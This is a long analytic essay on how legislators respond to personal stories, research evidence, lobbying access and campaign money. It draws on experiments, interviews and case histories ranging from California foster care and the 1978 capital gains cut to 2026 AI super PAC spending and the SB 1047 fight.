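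The statistical evidence for a backfire is weak. A *p* value of .044 is just under the usual threshold of .05, and the 95 per cent confidence interval it implies runs from roughly −0.71 to −0.01, so the true effect could be a sizeable fall or almost nothing. Testing several outcomes also makes a chance finding more likely. With four independent measures and no real effect, at least one would fall below .05 about 19 per cent of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .0125 for four tests. None of the comparisons between the story and no message meets it. The researchers had registered predictions in advance only for support and intention to act. Correcting for those two alone gives a threshold of .025, which the result for intention still misses.

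Still, all eight comparisons go against the story, and the story combined with the plain argument also did slightly worse on every measure than the argument alone. The same legislators answered all the questions, though, and someone who opposes childcare spending will tend to answer all of them accordingly, so the eight comparisons are closer to one result than to eight. A backfire is plausible, but another experiment would have to repeat it before anyone relied on it.

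The evidence that the story did not increase support is stronger. The confidence interval for its effect on support runs from about −0.69 to +0.15, so a gain as large as the 0.30 points that Cynthia's story produced among the public is unlikely.

The low response rate limits whom the results describe, but it cannot by itself create a difference between groups, because the researchers assigned messages at random among the people who took part. About 60 per cent of participants were Democrats, and people who answer a long survey on childcare may care about the subject more than their colleagues do. A smaller concern is that the researchers dropped 58 people who had spent less than 20 seconds on a message. They had announced this rule in advance, but it could not apply to the group with no message, so people who rushed through the survey stayed in that group.

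In another study that autumn, Winett's team found that the same story raised support among ordinary Americans of both parties, and that it worked better than the plain argument among those least likely to favour the policies. The researchers offer several explanations for why legislators responded differently from the public. Most legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members may already have had a record on it. Legislators must weigh costs and bargain with colleagues. They also tell stories to promote their own bills, which may make them suspicious of other people's. Fiscal liberals began with average support of 6.36 out of 7, so few of them could move up. Republicans began at about 3.2 and had plenty of room to move up, but the story lowered their agreement with the favourable statements more than it lowered Democrats'.

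### How officials respond to research findings

A legislator who resists a story may still respond to data. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, describes an online experiment by Bergan, Amakoh and colleagues with 232 mayors, councillors and other local officials in the United States. Each official saw strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Two of the policies, cash assistance and rent control, appeal mainly to liberals, and the other two, "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence, appeal mainly to conservatives.

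Strong evidence, drawn from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, drawn from a single small study or an anecdotal report such as a local news story about one cash programme in Birmingham, Alabama, barely changed anyone's opinion. Because the weak category mixed anecdotes with small studies, the experiment cannot show the effect of an anecdote alone. The researchers also used real evidence instead of writing matched examples, so the strong and weak versions may have differed in more than quality. The officials came from a database of more than 15,000, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in research.

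*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) also found, in a national survey, that local and state policymakers updated their views in response to expert evidence. Neither experiment supports the idea that politicians decide everything by ideology.

Officials are much worse at telling good evidence from bad. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. On average, they gave less weight to imprecise estimates, correlations, and studies of whoever was easiest to recruit, but a majority still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When a study reported a large effect, weak research persuaded them as much as strong research. More professional politicians were no better at evaluating evidence.

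This matters for the executive with the eye program, because the gap between 91 and 78 detected cases in 100 is large. If senators behave like these officials, the gap may impress them equally whether it comes from a careful trial at 40 varied clinics or a poor one at clinics the company picked. A witness can mislead a committee with a flattering study as easily as with a grateful patient's story.

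Prior beliefs also affect how politicians read plain numbers. Danish researchers gave politicians figures showing which of two suppliers had provided a public service better, then asked them which had done better. Some politicians saw the suppliers labelled A and B, and others saw them labelled public and private. Politicians tended to read the figures in line with their existing views on private provision. The researchers expected more evidence to overcome this bias, but they report in Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that it strengthened the influence of prior attitudes. A sample of 1,000 Danish citizens gave roughly the same results.

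Christensen and Moynihan repeated this kind of experiment but asked people to write an argument for their answer. Writing an argument made members of the public less biased but politicians more biased, possibly because politicians are used to defending positions and are penalized for seeming inconsistent. Hearings also require legislators to explain themselves in front of others, so they may be a poor place to change minds with either stories or figures.

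Some politicians avoid unwelcome evidence. In *The Politics of Evidence Selection*, researchers offered Austrian candidates a choice between evidence that benefit cuts reduce migration and evidence that the cuts increase poverty among immigrants. Candidates of the far-right Freedom Party disproportionately chose the evidence that suited their position, while centrists' choices were more balanced. Selective reading may therefore be more a habit of some parties than of politicians in general.

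### Why the results differ

The four experiments that used stories differed in almost every part of their design.

| Experiment | Issue | What the researchers compared the story with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | AI | A description of the sender, or expert information | More clicks than the description, about as many as the information |
| Cruz | One local hospital | A figure that contradicted it | The story outweighed the figure |
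| Niederdeppe and colleagues | Food shops in poor areas | No message, a community story, or a map | More objections to one boy's story, no gain in support |
| Winett and colleagues | Childcare | No message or a plain argument | No gain in support, possibly a loss |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Cruz asked whether a story or a figure weighs more when both are present, while Winett and colleagues asked whether a story changes legislators' existing positions. A story could easily outweigh a figure and still leave those positions unchanged. For example, Rosa's case might make senators forget the false-alarm rate without changing how any of them votes.

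The outcomes also required different amounts of commitment, from clicking a link to promising to introduce a bill. Stories did worse as the commitment grew, but no single experiment measured all these outcomes with the same story, so the pattern could have other causes.

Familiarity is another likely explanation. Cruz's officials knew only two sentences about Jorge's hospital, so they had to base their rating on those. Childcare was a familiar subject, and in the experiment by Winett and colleagues, average support was 4.94 before the messages and 4.93 afterwards. Niederdeppe and colleagues similarly found no effect on support for farmers' markets, which legislators already liked. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement with messages about AI in states that had not yet passed laws on it. These results fit the idea that stories work best before people have made up their minds. However, none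 of these researchers varied familiarity at random, and the issues also differed in other ways.

Party matters most on issues where the parties have already taken sides. Republicans supported the childcare policies 2.96 points less than Democrats on the seven-point scale, about eleven times the difference between those who received the story and those who received no message. But in the AI experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded similarly to both themes. Cruz also found similar effects on the left and right when the subject was how well a hospital treated its patients.

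By inference, familiarity and party should matter for technology bills too. AI seems to have been new to legislators in 2021, so a vivid story then might have shaped opinions that are now harder to change. The more a technology bill resembles childcare, which members have voted on and parties disagree about, the less a story should change their support. A story may have more effect on a narrow technical question that no legislator has considered, such as how to license eye programs.

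The messages in these experiments also came from researchers or a nonpartisan think tank. A technology executive has money at stake, which might make legislators more suspicious, or she may be famous, which might make them more attentive. The experiments used written messages that take two minutes to read, whereas an executive speaks in person, answers questions, and often has lobbyists who visit the same offices before and after the hearing.

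Researchers could run a direct test by sending state legislators Rosa's story under the company's name, the same story under a patients' group's name, the trial result alone, or nothing. They could ask for opinions on the licence a week later, and then check who cosponsored the bill. The public record of cosponsors would be especially valuable because it includes legislators who don't answer surveys, and response rates are only 7 or 8 per cent.

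## Outside experiments, what decides whether testimony counts?

In an experiment, a legislator reads one message and answers questions about it. At a real hearing, she may know the witness, need a colleague's vote on another bill, or owe one side a favour. Researchers have studied real testimony by interviewing legislators, reconstructing how a law passed, and searching the text of hearings and bills. These methods are weaker than experiments at separating causes, but they deal with real decisions. They also raise the possibility that access and money decide the outcome and the story only makes it look better.

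### What legislators say

In 2012, interviewers telephoned state legislators across the United States and asked how committee testimony influenced their decisions. In *“Hearing from all sides”*, Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues (2015) analysed the answers of 862 legislators, half of those the interviewers contacted. About 81 per cent said testimony was at least somewhat influential, although 18 per cent said its influence depended on factors such as whether they had already made up their minds. Only 6 per cent said testimony changed their votes. The most common effect they described was greater awareness of an issue.

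The wording of the question makes both figures uncertain. Interviewers asked *how* testimony influenced decisions, which presumes that it does, so 81 per cent may be too high. They did not ask directly whether testimony had ever changed a vote. The 6 per cent who said it had did so unprompted, so the true share could be larger.

Legislators who found testimony influential talked most about the witness. They wanted someone credible who knew the subject, and one remarked that it doesn't take long to "sort out the liars". Nearly half mentioned the content, mainly reliable information and data, while fewer mentioned personal stories.

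These answers may flatter the people who gave them. A legislator would probably rather tell an interviewer that she trusts experts than that a sad story swayed her, and she may not know which of them influenced her. In the experiment by Musolff and colleagues, stories swayed even some people who denied it. Moreland-Russell and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the answers against what legislators did.

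Longer interviews about particular bills gave different results. Woodruff (2018), in *Lawmakers' Use of Evidence in Making Reproductive and Maternal Health Policy*, interviewed 26 state legislators and three aides in Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia. When she asked what had shaped their decisions on abortion, they often told stories. A Virginia Republican who supported a ban after 20 weeks described a local woman whose doctors had advised her to end a pregnancy, and who then had a healthy son. Ten people had replied to her Facebook post with similar accounts. He admitted that he had seen no research on such misdiagnoses, but concluded that they were "very widespread".

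Woodruff argues that legislators see personal cases as more "real" than scientific studies, perhaps because they suspect researchers of having an agenda. One Democrat said that anecdotes from friends who were doctors provided "real evidence, to back up the statistics". That remark could also mean only that a story makes statistics more believable to someone who already accepts them.

None of the 29 said research had formed or changed their view on abortion. ANSIRH's *Scientific evidence is less important than stories*, a summary from a reproductive health research group, concludes that stories and trusted contacts influenced legislators more than evidence did. But the interviews don't show that stories changed anyone's position either. Every Democrat in the sample supported abortion rights and every Republican supported restrictions, and the Virginia Republican's story supported a view he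 already held.

Stories may have had more effect on which problems the legislators took up. Most were unconcerned about drinking in pregnancy, although disorders linked to it may affect 2 to 5 per cent of American schoolchildren. They were much more worried about opioids, and Woodruff found that anecdotes contributed more to this urgency than research did.

The subject of a bill may explain much of the difference between the telephone survey and Woodruff's interviews. Karen and Bret Bogenschneider, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, report that legislators they interviewed in Indiana and Wisconsin said research counted for little on moral issues such as abortion, or where a tragic story had aroused strong feelings. One Republican said that when a bill is named after a person, "you know research is screwed". The legislators said research counted for more on new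 or technical issues, and early in the process, before members had taken positions. Another Republican estimated that technical issues make up about 80 per cent of a legislature's work.

Licensing eye programs is a technical issue, so these accounts suggest that the trial data should matter more than Rosa's story. If the sponsors named the bill after a patient harmed by a faulty program, the data might matter much less.

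Legislators in this research also told interviewers that they judge a study more by its source than its methods. Because they have to bargain, they want evidence their opponents will also accept, and they find nonpartisan research scarce. A company's own trial would therefore face some of the same suspicion as its anecdotes.

Some legislators count anecdotes as research. In *Putting meat on the bones of data*, Day reports that the legislators she and Karen Bogenschneider interviewed mostly defined research as scientists do, mentioning peer review, sound statistics and lack of bias. They also included anecdotes, but one legislator called them "not primary". Colleagues had nominated these legislators as exemplary users of research, so they probably value it more than most legislators do.

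### How California extended foster care

A detailed history of one law can show which evidence advocates used, and when. Mosley and Gibson (2017), in *Strategic use of evidence in state-level policymaking*, studied a California law that let young people stay in foster care past age 18. They interviewed 38 people, including 16 advocates and funders but only six legislators and legislative staff, and compared their accounts with documents. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the law in September 2010, during a recession, when the state had a deficit of $40 billion according to Chapin Hall's *Partnership and the Politics of Care* (2015).

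A 2008 federal law created the opportunity by offering to share the cost with states that chose to support foster youth up to age 21. Nine organisations sponsored the California bill, including legal advocacy groups, the state social workers' union, the association of county welfare directors, and a group of current and former foster youth.

In the human services committee, the sponsors relied mainly on research showing that young people who left care at 18 often became homeless, had children early and did badly in education. Those who could stay in care longer were less often homeless and had less trouble with the law. The sponsors put these figures in nearly all their materials, and lawmakers soon broadly agreed that the policy made sense.

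The bill then went to the appropriations committee, where the dispute was about cost. California already paid relatives who became guardians of foster children, and the federal law would now cover part of that expense. The sponsors proposed to spend the savings on extended care, so they could present the bill as costing nothing extra. They also agreed to phase it in by age and to exclude most group homes, which are expensive. Foundations paid for an analysis that predicted a return of $2.40 to the state for each dollar spent, mostly because young people who stayed in education would earn more and pay more tax.

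The sponsors and the state's social services department also disagreed about how many young people would stay. The department expected most to stay. The sponsors, who worked with foster youth, believed that many hated the system and would leave, so they estimated lower costs. The department was closer, since 75 to 90 per cent stayed. If the sponsors had assumed that half would stay (an invented figure), the law would have covered 50 to 80 per cent more young people than they forecast.

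This mistake shows how personal experience can enter a debate as a number. A legislator who would question a social worker's anecdote might accept a spreadsheet based on the same impressions. Similarly, the executive with the eye program might talk to a few customers and use their answers to estimate how many clinics would abandon it if a licence were required.

Personal stories became the sponsors' main evidence only after the cost dispute. The sponsors wanted large majorities from both parties so that the governor would find it hard to refuse. Foster youth visited every member of the legislature several times. One young man described how his foster mother gave him a cake on his 18th birthday, then asked where he would go when he moved out that afternoon. He hadn't known that he had to leave. About a year after the law passed, several lawmakers and staff told the researchers this story without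 prompting.

Mosley and Gibson conclude that research persuaded lawmakers that the policy would work, cost evidence persuaded them that the state could afford it, and stories motivated them to act. One interviewee attributed perhaps half of the success to the young people's visits.

That estimate probably overstates the stories' influence. Graeber and colleagues found that people forget statistics faster than stories, so people looking back on a law may credit the birthday cake story with influence that the forgotten figures had. Advocates also have reason to think that their efforts mattered. Foster youth had lobbied the legislature for years, while earlier bills to extend care failed, mainly because of their cost. The difference by 2010 was the federal money.

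The stories may still have determined how the state used that money. No law required California to spend the roughly $35 million in savings on foster youth, and the state could have used it to reduce the deficit. Lawmakers had to believe that these young people deserved the money more than other groups did, which a cost analysis could not show.

This was also an easy case for stories to influence, because the only organised opposition came from people worried about the budget. The sponsors had powerful allies, including the speaker of the state assembly, who co-authored the bill. One advocate said it would have failed if the county welfare directors had opposed it.

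### What the records show

Lists of witnesses, such as the one Ban and colleagues compiled, cover thousands of hearings but show only who got to speak. *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, a data set and article, records when economists, psychologists and other social scientists appeared, and shows that they came from an increasingly wide range of organisations. Neither source measures whether members of Congress listened.

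Transcripts show how witnesses try to earn trust. *Contested narratives* analyses testimony from 29 people on a Louisiana abortion bill. All but two began by stating a profession, an institution or some other relevant role. Even on a subject where personal experience matters so much, speakers seem to have expected legislators to consider who they were before what they said.

The range of witnesses may matter too. *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions* found that wider participation in the legislative process was associated with outcomes that favoured public health. The additional witnesses may have persuaded legislators, or bills with broad support may have attracted more witnesses.

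It is similarly unclear whether research language helps bills pass. Penn State's *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* describes a study of 27,703 state bills on child abuse and neglect from 2019 to 2024. About 40 per cent contained terms such as "evidence-based" or "risk factors", and these bills tended to do better. But legislators with more staff may be both more likely to write such bills and better at passing them, and a bill can contain the phrase "evidence-based" without resting on good evidence.

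*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) tested whether legislators knew what proposed policies would cost or save, whether they learned from expert research on the question, and whether their opinions of the policies reflected that research. It compared legislators with a large sample of the public. Legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, and they reasoned no better than other people. Expert research made their beliefs more accurate, and by the time they voted on bills, they appeared to be acting on accurate beliefs.

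The researchers attribute this to legislative institutions and procedures, since the legislators had no special skill. A story might therefore mislead a member early in the process but lose its effect once analysts report on the bill. The California sponsors' mistaken forecast shows that this correction can fail even on budgets, where the state employs people to check the figures.

The correction may be even weaker for technology bills. The study measured beliefs about budgets, and a budget analyst can estimate what a licensing office would cost. But unless the committee has technical staff or independent witnesses, there may be nobody responsible for checking how often the eye program raises a false alarm.

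### Does access do the work?

A large company can hire lobbyists, support campaigns and point to the voters it employs. These advantages could win it meetings, an invitation to testify and sympathetic questions. Its executive might then tell the committee a moving story that has no effect on its decision.

The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff offered a subtler version in 2006, describing lobbying as a "legislative subsidy". In this view, lobbyists mainly give friendly legislators information and help so that they can do more of what they already want to do, and put less effort into converting opponents. Mosley and Gibson cite the idea to explain why the foster care sponsors concentrated on informing and motivating allies. A story can be part of the subsidy because it gives an ally something to repeat to colleagues and reporters.

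Some evidence suggests that relationships matter. In *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use of State Legislators*, legislators who worked on cancer control emphasised relationships when choosing sources of information, while advocates cared more about objectivity. In *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control*, a Republican said that without lobbyists, legislators would have no time or resources to research both sides. Legislators in that study said they checked lobbyists' facts, though they had an obvious reason to say so.

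Former legislators in the tobacco study valued their own constituents even more than they valued lobbyists, especially constituents whom smoking had harmed. This suggests that the same story persuades legislators more when a constituent tells it. Rosa might persuade her own senator better than the executive could on her behalf.

*Using narratives to impact health policy-making* describes an unusually systematic use of local stories. In 1994, a state agency in the south-eastern United States wanted to protect maternity coverage under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It ran a telephone hotline and turned the calls into thousands of summaries, each three to eight sentences long, sorted by county and month. Legislators could read about people near home and see that there were many of them. Such a collection is fair evidence only if it also includes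 callers whose experiences don't help the agency's case.

Constituents can influence votes without a large campaign budget. Bergan (2023), in *Seeking Policy Impact?*, evaluated a campaign in which New Hampshire residents e-mailed their legislators in favour of smoke-free workplaces. The e-mails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to explain if only donors and professional lobbyists matter. It is also far larger than one would expect when 6 per cent of legislators volunteered that testimony changes their votes, although e-mails from voters differ from testimony by witnesses.

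The result doesn't show that the e-mails' arguments or stories persuaded anyone. The e-mails also told legislators that some voters cared about the issue, and a legislator might respond to that alone. In a separate survey experiment, Bergan and his colleagues found that local officials thought constituents who disagreed with them understood the issue less well, but that this effect was smaller when the constituents cited a study. A citation can therefore work partly as a credential, like a witness's title.

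### What the AI industry's campaign money bought

If money decides AI policy, the industry's campaign spending in 2026 should have won it the policies it wanted. Much of that spending went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give the money to candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending by super PACs focused on AI, with $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The industry was on both sides. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are major donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. The AI company Anthropic backs Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

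Leading the Future did badly in November's general election. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts this as the network's only competitive race and Gage counts three, but both say the network lost every competitive race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

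This is weak evidence about the power of money, because Democrats won across the country and flipped more than 40 House seats. The Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, so a candidate's party predicted the result better than the donors' views on AI. Voters' views on AI are also hard to separate from the national mood. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living.

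Campaign groups can also gain influence without changing who wins. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. Money can do little to change the result in a safe seat, but it may earn the winner's goodwill. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that AI companies and investors also spend to send a message.

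The message may be a threat. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. Bores lost, even though Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The winner also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an obvious ally, but a legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill might remember the $8.1 million. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry groups less after November, which assumes that some of the groups' earlier influence came from fear.

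None of this spending took place at a hearing, and it can't show whether a donor's testimony carries more weight than anyone else's.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about the same events. The table assumes that a company wants undecided legislators to oppose a bill.

| Test | If the story persuades | If access does the work | If the story equips allies |
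|---|---|---|---|
| One lobbyist takes a story to some offices and a technical brief to others | Undecided members move more after the story | Both groups respond alike | Allies repeat the story, but undecided members don't move |
| A witness without money or lobbyists tells an equally good story | Undecided members move about as much | Few members move | Members who already agree take up the story |
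| The company stops its campaign spending but keeps telling the story | Support holds | Support falls | Allies keep using the story |

An advocacy group could run the first test by randomly choosing which offices hear the story. Because the same lobbyist would visit every office, any difference would come from the message. The researchers would have to record members' positions beforehand, then track their speeches, amendments and cosponsorships. A large enough trial could also vary whether a lobbyist or a local constituent makes the visit.

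Past hearings offer a cheaper but less reliable test. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collects 32,435 transcripts of congressional hearings held between 1997 and early 2024, with lists of witnesses and the bills under discussion. Researchers could identify testimony that contains stories, match the witnesses to lobbying and donation records, and check what members did next. But chairs choose witnesses to suit their plans. A committee that already intends to drop the licence may invite the executive for that reason, and her story would then seem to have worked.

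Comparing members of the same committee would avoid part of this problem. Some members miss a hearing because another committee meets at the same time, which has little to do with the witness. If those who heard Rosa's story later acted differently from absent colleagues with similar records, the story would be a more likely cause than the company's donations.

The new Congress will provide another test from January 2027. If the industry's testimony worked because members feared campaign spending, the same stories should now have less effect on returning members. But those members have also seen colleagues lose their seats and voters turn against data centres, so researchers would need to compare members who faced a real threat from industry money with members who never did.

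## Do founder and small-business stories win legislators over?

An executive who tells a committee how she started her company is also arguing about policy. Senators who hear about the eye program's founder, her rented garage and the eleven investors who refused her may conclude that she deserves her success and that having to get a licence would have stopped her. None of the experiments on legislators described earlier tested a founder story, so the evidence comes from real campaigns. In each campaign, legislators also encountered lobbying, economic forecasts and news that could have persuaded them without the story.

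### What a founder story implies

A founder story usually has four parts: a humble start, a risk, an insight that other people missed, and a reward. The humble start suggests that anyone could do the same. Because the founder risked her savings or career, her profit looks like fair payment and a tax on it looks like a penalty. If she alone saw the opportunity, nobody else seems to have much claim to the proceeds.

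A story about one founder could lead legislators to credit her for a success that also depended on employees, investors and public research. This is an inference from Iyengar's work on television news and blame.

The claim that rules would stop the next founder is a separate and better argument. Suppose the licence for eye programs costs $300,000. A new firm with $500,000 in the bank would lose most of its money, while a company with $1 billion in sales would hardly notice. This is a reason to make the licence cheaper for small firms, but not to spare the large firm whose founder is testifying.

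### Garages and governments

Audia and Rider (2005), in *A Garage and an Idea*, compared how often people think companies start in garages and similar places with how often they do. They asked 204 business students and 79 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area what share of entrepreneurs start out in a garage, basement, dorm room or kitchen. The students' average guess was 48 per cent and the residents' was 30 per cent. The researchers then interviewed 32 of a random sample of 90 American start-ups that had received venture capital in late 2004. Eight of the 32, or 25 per cent, had started in a garage, a dorm room or a founder's home, and all eight moved out once they found an office.

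Garage start-ups are therefore not especially rare. The sample has only 32 companies, so the true share could be between about 13 and 42 per cent, a range that includes the residents' guess. The sample also leaves out businesses without venture capital, which may be more likely to start at home.

The interviews fit less well with the idea of a lone outsider. Of the 32 companies, 29 were in a business related to the founders' earlier experience, and 21 had founders who were already colleagues, friends or relatives. The most famous garage stories follow this pattern. David Packard had worked at General Electric, and he and William Hewlett made many of their early devices in another company's foundry because their garage lacked space and equipment. Steve Wozniak was a Hewlett-Packard employee when he built Apple's first computer. Hennessey's *Turns Out Apple Didn't Start in a Garage After All*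 quotes Wozniak calling the garage story "overblown" and saying that "we did no designs there".

Founder stories also tend to omit the government. The historian Margaret O'Mara, author of *The Code* (2019), told Good Authority that Cold War research money flowed to universities and private contractors in Silicon Valley, and that NASA's orders drove down the price of microchips until they could sell commercially. Ross Perot ran for president as a self-made businessman, but O'Mara says his fortune came from processing data for Medicare and Medicaid, two federal health programmes. A statement in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing from the late 1970s acknowledged nearly a billion dollars of federal research money after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, but added that industry had more than matched it.

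Public money weakens the argument that the industry grew because the government stayed away. Founders who received it may still have taken risks, and a particular rule might still deter them. If a public grant had paid for the eye program's trial, the founder might still have risked her savings, but senators could reasonably ask what the public should get in return.

### A song for Congress

The electronics industry won a large cut in capital gains tax in 1978 with a campaign about small, young companies. The tax applies to the profit from selling an asset, such as shares in a start-up. Congress had raised it in 1969 and 1976, and by 1978 the top effective rate was 49 per cent, according to *The Forgotten Lawmaker Behind the Venture Capital Revolution* (Lucier, 2026). President Jimmy Carter wanted to raise it further.

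The industry's spokesman was Edwin Zschau, the president of a computer-equipment company and a chairman of the American Electronics Association. The Nation's *How Silicon Valley Hacked the Economy* describes how he and his allies presented the capital gains tax cut as a way to help small businesses and create jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Public Testimony* (1978) reports that Zschau also gave a Senate subcommittee survey data from the association's members, which he said documented a serious shortage of capital that had worsened since the 1969 tax increase.

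Zschau also wrote and recorded a folk song, "The Old Risk Capital Blues". In *On capital gains taxes, Biden should look back at history*, published in The Hill, the lobbyist Mark Bloomfield recalls that he and Zschau pushed a shopping cart full of copies around the halls of Congress. An industry colleague supplied what Bloomfield calls "real live stories" to go with the survey.

Opponents at the Senate hearing asked who would receive the money. Treasury Secretary Michael Blumenthal said four-fifths of the benefit to individuals would go to people with incomes over $100,000. A witness for the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, said two-thirds would go to 37,000 taxpayers with incomes above $200,000. Michael Graetz, another witness, pointed out that only about 30 per cent of capital gains came from company shares. He argued that most of the lost revenue would go to people selling land, timber,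 cattle and tax shelters.

David Stockman, who supported the cut, replied that the Treasury's tables counted the gain itself as income, so someone with a moderate salary who sold an asset once in a lifetime would appear rich that year. Supporters also told stories about such people. In a television debate, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Capital Gains Tax*, one read a letter from a 75-year-old, and the Treasury answered with its figure for high earners. The letter could be accurate even if its writer was not a typical beneficiary.

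The economic forecasts differed far more than the stories did. One economist who supported the cut estimated that it would raise share prices by 40 per cent. Merrill Lynch's model assumed 4 to 6 per cent, and the economist Otto Eckstein expected about 3 per cent. Daniel Brill of the Treasury said that correcting one statistical error reduced the 40 per cent estimate to 9 per cent. A senator with no training in economics would have struggled to choose among these figures and might have found it easier to judge whether Zschau seemed honest.

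Zschau pitched a capital gains tax cut to William Steiger, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, in March 1978, and Steiger proposed a cut to 28 per cent almost immediately. Democrats held 25 of the 37 seats on his committee, but the House passed the cut in August and Carter signed it in November. *The Case for Ending the Capital Gains Tax* (Bartlett, 1985) calls Zschau's testimony "key" to changing Congress's mind.

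Bartlett supported the cut, though, as did most of the people who tell this history, and Congress had other reasons to act. Because of inflation, people were paying tax on gains that only reflected rising prices. In June, Californians had voted to limit their property taxes, and Graetz worried that Congress would misread that vote as a demand for any tax cut. Steiger could also tell Democrats that the tax had brought in $7.2 billion in 1968 but $4.8 billion in 1969, after the rate rose. This is weak evidence that the higher rate reduced revenue, since share prices were already falling, but it let Democrats vote for a tax cut without appearing to give up revenue. The song may have won Zschau some attention, but nothing in the record suggests that it decided votes.

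Supporters later turned the tax cut itself into a success story. Lucier reports that investors raised more venture capital in the last quarter of 1978 than in the decade until then. In 1979, however, the Labor Department told pension funds they could invest in venture capital, so the boom that followed had at least two possible causes.

Steve Jobs had less luck four years later. In 1982, according to The Nation's *How Silicon Valley Broke the Economy*, he offered to give a computer to every American school if Congress granted Apple large tax write-offs for the donations. He lobbied in person for two weeks and was frustrated that the tax cuts weren't happening, as an interviewer for Marketplace (2019) recalled. Jobs had the best-known founder story in the industry, but he was asking for a benefit designed for one company. Zschau's proposal also helped landowners, shareholders and people selling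 their businesses, which gave him many more allies.

### Four chief executives in 2020

Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified by video to the House antitrust subcommittee on 29 July 2020. They could no longer claim to run small companies. Roll Call (2020) reported that the hearing ended a 13-month bipartisan investigation of their market power, for which the subcommittee had gathered at least 1.3 million documents.

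Several of the executives began with personal stories. Bezos talked about his parents and grandparents. Pichai, who grew up in India, described his amazement when he came to the United States for graduate school and found a lab full of computers he could use whenever he wanted. Next TV's *Big Tech Execs Pitch American Success Stories to Hill* quotes him linking that experience to Chrome, the free browser he helped create at Google. In Pichai's story, Google gives other people the opportunity the lab gave him, so a listener may come to see a restriction on Google as a restriction on those people.

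Beekmans, Maly and Van Hout (2023), in *‘Here in the US’*, studied the four opening statements using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of a text for its beliefs and claims to power. They chose the statements because the executives' beliefs clashed with those of politicians at the hearing. They found that the statements blended personal stories with national ideals and corporate values, presenting the companies as guides who lead individuals to opportunity through technology and as politically neutral servants of American dominance in the world.

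Beekmans and colleagues argue that the statements described competition within the United States as taking place among Big Tech companies, and competition abroad as a contest between nations with opposing ideologies. This account leaves out the rivalry between the four companies and smaller firms, which was the main subject of the investigation.

A study like this can show what the executives chose to emphasise, though other researchers might interpret the same passages differently. It can't show whether the statements persuaded any member of Congress, because the researchers analysed only the statements. To measure an effect, they would have needed to know members' opinions of the companies before and after hearing the statements, and the opinions of similar members who heard a plain account of market shares instead.

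The questioning, which gives a rough idea of the reaction, was hostile. Fortune (2020) reports that members spent five and a half hours on accusations of unfair practices, including competitors' description of Amazon as a drug dealer. The chair, David Cicilline, opened by asking Pichai why Google steals content. The Markup (2020) contrasts this with Pichai's 2018 appearance, when several Democrats used their time to defend Google. It says Republicans mostly asked whether the companies were biased against conservatives. *Big Tech Reveals the Flaw in Citizens United*, from the anti-monopoly group American Compass, gives a more generous account and says that members of both parties focused on market power.

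In October 2020, the subcommittee's Democratic staff published a report that found monopoly power at all four companies and recommended that Congress consider breaking them up. Founder stories were unlikely to sway subcommittee members who had spent a year collecting evidence and had a position to defend. When one patient's story swayed Cruz's officials, they knew only two sentences about the hospital.

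Congress still failed to pass the main bills to break up or restrain the companies before its term ended in January 2023. The executives' stories probably don't explain this failure, since the companies also lobbied heavily during those two years and the parties disagreed about which problems to fix.

### Start-ups as victims in California

In 2024, investors told a small-business story on a larger scale to oppose SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes from very powerful AI models, such as mass deaths from a weapon or more than $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would have required developers of these models to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down in an emergency.

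The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator led the opposition on behalf of "little tech", meaning start-ups. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz said founders felt "blindsided". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed a letter from Y Combinator. In these accounts, founders were victims of the state.

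Much larger companies also opposed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Andreessen Horowitz had more than $35 billion in committed capital. It had a real interest in start-ups, having invested in nearly 100 companies developing AI, but a senator who heard only about struggling founders would not have learned who else stood to gain from the bill's defeat.

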